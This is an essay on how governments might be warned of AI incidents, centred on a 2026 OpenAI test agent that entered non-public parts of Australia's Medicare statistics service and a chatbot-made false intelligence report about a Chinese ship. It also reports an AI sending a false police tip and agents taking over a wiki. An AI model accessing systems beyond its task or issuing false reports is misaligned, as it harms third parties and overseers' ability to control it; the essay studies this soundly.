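### An intrusion in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software and the internet. The agent was researching medical spending in Australia and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia.

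Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament in November. The last row comes from AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Dates and times are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the service | 0 |
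| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the service has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of it | 92 |
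| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it with reporters in New York | 97 |

Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in California at the time.

For most of the first 54 days, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done. The company found out when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. It wrote to Australia 29 days later, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that somebody checks that inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes. The news then took more than a week to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. It is unclear when OpenAI told the American government, or whether it did so before the story became public.

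A staffed line between Washington and Canberra could have saved most of the last nine days before Albanese's office heard, but none of the first 54. The 29-day delay in between depended on the company, which had the facts and was free to pass them on.

Suppose the server had belonged to China's health ministry. If Chinese technicians had noticed the intrusion in July and asked Washington about it, American officials would have truthfully denied knowing about it, but a guilty government would have denied it too. From the middle of August, OpenAI could have told CAISI, the federal office that already has agreements to test major American developers' models before release. The State Department could then have written to Beijing the same day to say that an American company's model had entered the server during a test without being told to, and that the company had found no sign that the model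 had read patients' records. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia contained much of this information and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

The delay was not unusual. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Company officials learned of this weeks before it became public but did not disclose it at the time, according to a Reuters investigation cited by CTech.

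None of these incidents caused an international crisis. The Australians were angry, but they learned of the intrusion from the company responsible, which belonged to an ally, and they had no reason to suspect an attack by the United States. An intrusion would be more dangerous if a rival found it before the company reported it.

### The Chinese ship

The second event, the false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, did not involve an escaped model. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

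According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the claim look like any other finished intelligence.

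Aircraft were already in the air and a boarding was close when officials "dug deeper into the report", according to the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. Checking the evidence behind the report was probably not routine, since the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output, according to Schuler.

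The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where it was bound. Huxiu's version goes further and says the parts were on their way to Iran.

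Before the aircraft took off, Washington could have asked Beijing what was on board. A denial would have proved little, and the question might have given the crew time to hide or dump the cargo. The CIA analysts had made the same point about denials in 1961, when they considered asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking. Beijing could have offered an inspection at the next port, which would have been more convincing but slower.

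If the boarding had gone ahead, the message would have been easier to write. Once the search party had found nothing, the president or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could have told Beijing within the hour that the intelligence was wrong, that the troops were leaving, and whether anyone was hurt. Either man would have known this from his own forces, and Beijing could have checked it with the ship's crew. Explaining how a chatbot had misled an analyst could have waited until the next day.

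This event had the same setting as 1963. Two governments were involved, and the one that made the mistake commanded the forces about to act on it. Johnson could have sent much the same message about a faulty radar. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot nearly misled the United States into a war "under direct human supervision", while the technology industry was preoccupied with models escaping control. He is right that the ship incident came closer to causing a war than anything that happened in Australia. But he goes too far in treating it as a near-extinction, because a boarding would still have had to lead to fighting, and the fighting to a nuclear war.

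The ship case also shows a difficulty with a separate line for AI incidents. Officials thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling until they took a second look, so nobody had a reason to call an AI office. Karson and Koh suggest a center with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, an idea they take from the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose deputy director is a serving military officer. During a mistaken boarding, that officer would be more useful than an AI specialist. The natural route for a message about the boarding would be the existing defence link or the presidents' hotline, provided that Beijing answered.

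### The number of parties

Australia does not belong to the US–China channel, so the channel would have carried nothing about the June intrusion. This limits what the channel can do, but it is a weak argument against having one. Most accidents of this kind concern two governments at a time, that of the developer's country and that of the country where the damage occurs. The United States and Australia had plenty of ways to talk. The United States and China are the pair most likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and they have the most to lose if they do.

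Karson and Koh would start with those two partly because both lead in advanced AI, and their design allows more members to join later. Adding members would probably do little harm for plain accident notices, judging by the nuclear and health systems.

Ruhl's third-country company is a harder case, and so is a model with published weights. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models. If criminals in Brazil used a copy of one of these models to attack an American hospital, Beijing might be able to explain how the model behaves, but it would not know who was running it or be able to stop them. Washington would need to contact Brazil. A two-member channel could still help by letting Beijing say early on that the model was a public copy and that the attack was not its own, but whether Washington believed this would depend on attribution.

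### Who can order it to stop

The two leaders were not in full control of their weapons. On 22 October 1962, before he announced the quarantine of Cuba, Kennedy wanted the Joint Chiefs to send the crews of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy a new order not to fire without his authority. His officials told him that standing orders already covered this, but he insisted. In June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, he had ordered special locks for American nuclear weapons in the hands of NATO forces, because until then little more than a few American guards had kept allied troops from using some of them. Eisenhower had also given certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach the president, and Kennedy inherited that arrangement.

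Khrushchev also lacked full control over the forces on his side. His officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking him, and Castro, an ally who did not take orders from Moscow, had told his own gunners to fire on American planes. Both governments knew this when they agreed on a hotline eight months later. In 1967 they used it to discuss a war that Israel had started against American advice.

This is a good reply to the claim that a hotline needs complete control, but it doesn't show that control is unimportant. The Soviet officers in Cuba belonged to a chain of command, and Khrushchev had a report on the shooting the next day and could tell them not to do it again. The agent in Australia belonged to no government's chain of command, and its developer took weeks to learn what it had done.

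AI accidents differ a good deal in how much control remains. OpenAI ran the June test itself, so it could have stopped the agent if somebody had been watching. In such a case the company has control, and a president must reach its engineers before promising Beijing that the model has stopped. A night-time telephone number at every large developer would do much to solve this problem. If thieves have copied the weights, however, the president has no equivalent number to call to have their copy stopped.

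Even then, the government could usefully warn the other side that it had lost control of its model, describe how to recognise the model and advise closing certain connections. But it could not promise what the model would do next. Soviet crews could check Johnson's message by watching his planes. A government that has lost control of a model cannot support its message by showing restraint, so it needs other evidence that it is telling the truth.

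### What developers must report

The weakest link in the Australian case was between the company and any government. Several governments have begun to pass laws about that link. The table gives the main rules that apply, or will soon apply, to large developers.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering an incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
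| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has occurred |
| The European Union's AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
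| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities or, for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

OpenAI had recorded the Australian incident by 12 August. China's deadline would have required a report that same day, and New York's, if it had applied, would have required one by about 15 August. California's would have required one by 27 August, two weeks before the e-mail to Services Australia.

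But all these deadlines start when the company finds out, so even the Chinese one would not have applied during the first 54 days. Shortening the deadlines further would achieve little unless developers also monitor their agents while they run, which a law could require. In the United States, the government's AI Action Plan already directs CAISI to establish standards for responding to AI incidents, and those standards could sensibly cover monitoring too.

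The Australian incident also probably would not have met the tests for reporting. California's law covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that looked at health statistics it shouldn't have seen probably fits none of these. The European code comes closer, with a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and this one was internal. The Chinese measures cover harm to an operator's own networks and data, so a developer in Hangzhou whose agent had entered a foreign server might reasonably conclude it had nothing to report.

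Legislators had good reasons for setting a high threshold for reporting. A company that reviews billions of runs will find many small oddities, and an emergency office would soon stop reading about them. But the number of injuries is the wrong test when the aim is to avoid a crisis. An agent that reads one file on a Chinese military server has hurt nobody, yet Washington would badly want to know about it within the hour. A rule written for this purpose would require a report whenever a model entered a foreign government's computers, whatever it did there.

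The four rules also create no duty to warn the foreign country concerned. California's emergency office may forward the reports it receives to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to. The government decides whether to warn the other country, as it did with Fukushima, except that Japan had already accepted a duty to notify under the 1986 convention. The Australian government now wants an AI safety law in 2027, but it would have limited force over tests that a company runs in California.

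None of this covers the ship case. The chatbot's developer had no accident to report, because the model had only given a wrong answer, as models often do. The analyst and the officers who trusted the report were the ones who needed a rule. If the finding had been labeled as AI-produced, the officers would have known to check it before sending up aircraft.

### Accident or order?

Even if Washington can tell Beijing promptly that an American model has broken into a Chinese server by accident, Beijing still has to decide whether to believe it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche thinks that without shared criteria the two countries could misread a technical event as an attack. Sisson points out that the victim might see the same thing whether a system malfunctioned, went beyond its instructions or was taken over by somebody else.

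The CIA analysts of 1961 expected Moscow to believe a warning about a single stray bomber, because no attacker would begin with one bomber and announce it. But a spy would begin by quietly breaking into one server, and a spy who was caught could conveniently blame an AI model that was being tested. If a private company owns the model, the excuse is more convenient because the government can also claim it didn't know.

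However, the excuse is useful only after the victim has noticed the intrusion, because a spy who is still hidden has no reason to tell the victim where to look. OpenAI's e-mail was believable because Services Australia hadn't known of the intrusion, and its staff confirmed the security flaw for themselves within five days. If the Australians had found the intruder in July and OpenAI had explained itself in September, the same explanation would have been much less believable, even between friends. Delay therefore gives the receiver less time to act on a warning and more reason to think it false.

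Records could help with a late warning. A developer normally keeps logs of what its agents were asked to do and what they did. OpenAI could say that its model had been trying to answer questions about Australian statistics, a task ordinary enough to be plausible. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts the log, along with others from the same test in which the agent had made repeated unwanted requests to websites in a dozen other countries. A determined sceptic would say the Americans had forged the logs. The logs might also reveal more about how the model works than OpenAI wanted a Chinese rival to know.

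Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel altogether. This should prevent accusations from wrecking the line, but the question of responsibility will still come up. A government that reports a runaway model has already said whose it is, and the receiver will most want to know whether anybody ordered its actions. In practice, the message would have to include a sentence on that, even if the officials who send it are forbidden to argue about the reply.

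### Weeks, hours and minutes

Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue think an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government with minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne. The deadlines in the laws are much longer. If officials had ten minutes, California's ordinary limit would be about 2,000 times as long, its emergency limit 144 times and the Chinese one-hour limit six times. OpenAI's notice to Australia took roughly 120,000 minutes.

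Writing faster could not close that gap. Johnson's quickest reply to Kosygin in 1967 took 27 minutes. Today's equipment is nearly instant, but officials would still have to work out what had happened, get permission and translate. Freeman expects permission alone to take days in China. Karson and Koh hope to avoid this by involving the Cyberspace Administration, which they think could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. That could work for incoming messages if Xi's office approved the procedure in advance, but it's harder to imagine for an outgoing confession.

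The 1963 hotline had a similar problem. A missile fired from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about half an hour, so the two governments had little hope of discussing it before it landed. They dealt with this partly by giving notice before missile tests.

Something like that might suit AI tests. Before running agents on the open internet, a developer could register the test with its own government, which would tell the other side which network addresses the agents would use and whom to call at any hour. A Chinese technician who saw odd traffic could look up the address and call the number before deciding that it was an attack. But Chinese hackers could use the list to find where American companies test their newest models, an American spy could operate from a listed address, and stolen models would not be listed. Both governments would have to decide whether fewer false alarms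 were worth these drawbacks, and they might well decide differently for military systems than for civilian ones.

Reporting an event while still investigating it, as Jiang suggests, would also save time, but not enough for an exchange lasting a few minutes. The main protection in an exchange that short is a limit on what machines may do without a person, such as the rule Sisson proposed.

Neither of the two 2026 events was nearly that fast. The intrusion in Australia took months to come to light, and the officials who stopped the boarding had time to go back through an intelligence report. A slower decision would probably follow a fast exchange between machines. If two automated systems disabled each other's servers in ten minutes, the leaders would then have to decide whether to respond with missiles, ships or sanctions, all of which take longer to prepare. During those hours, a message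 that nobody had ordered the first move could still reach them, if the company that owned the system had told its government.
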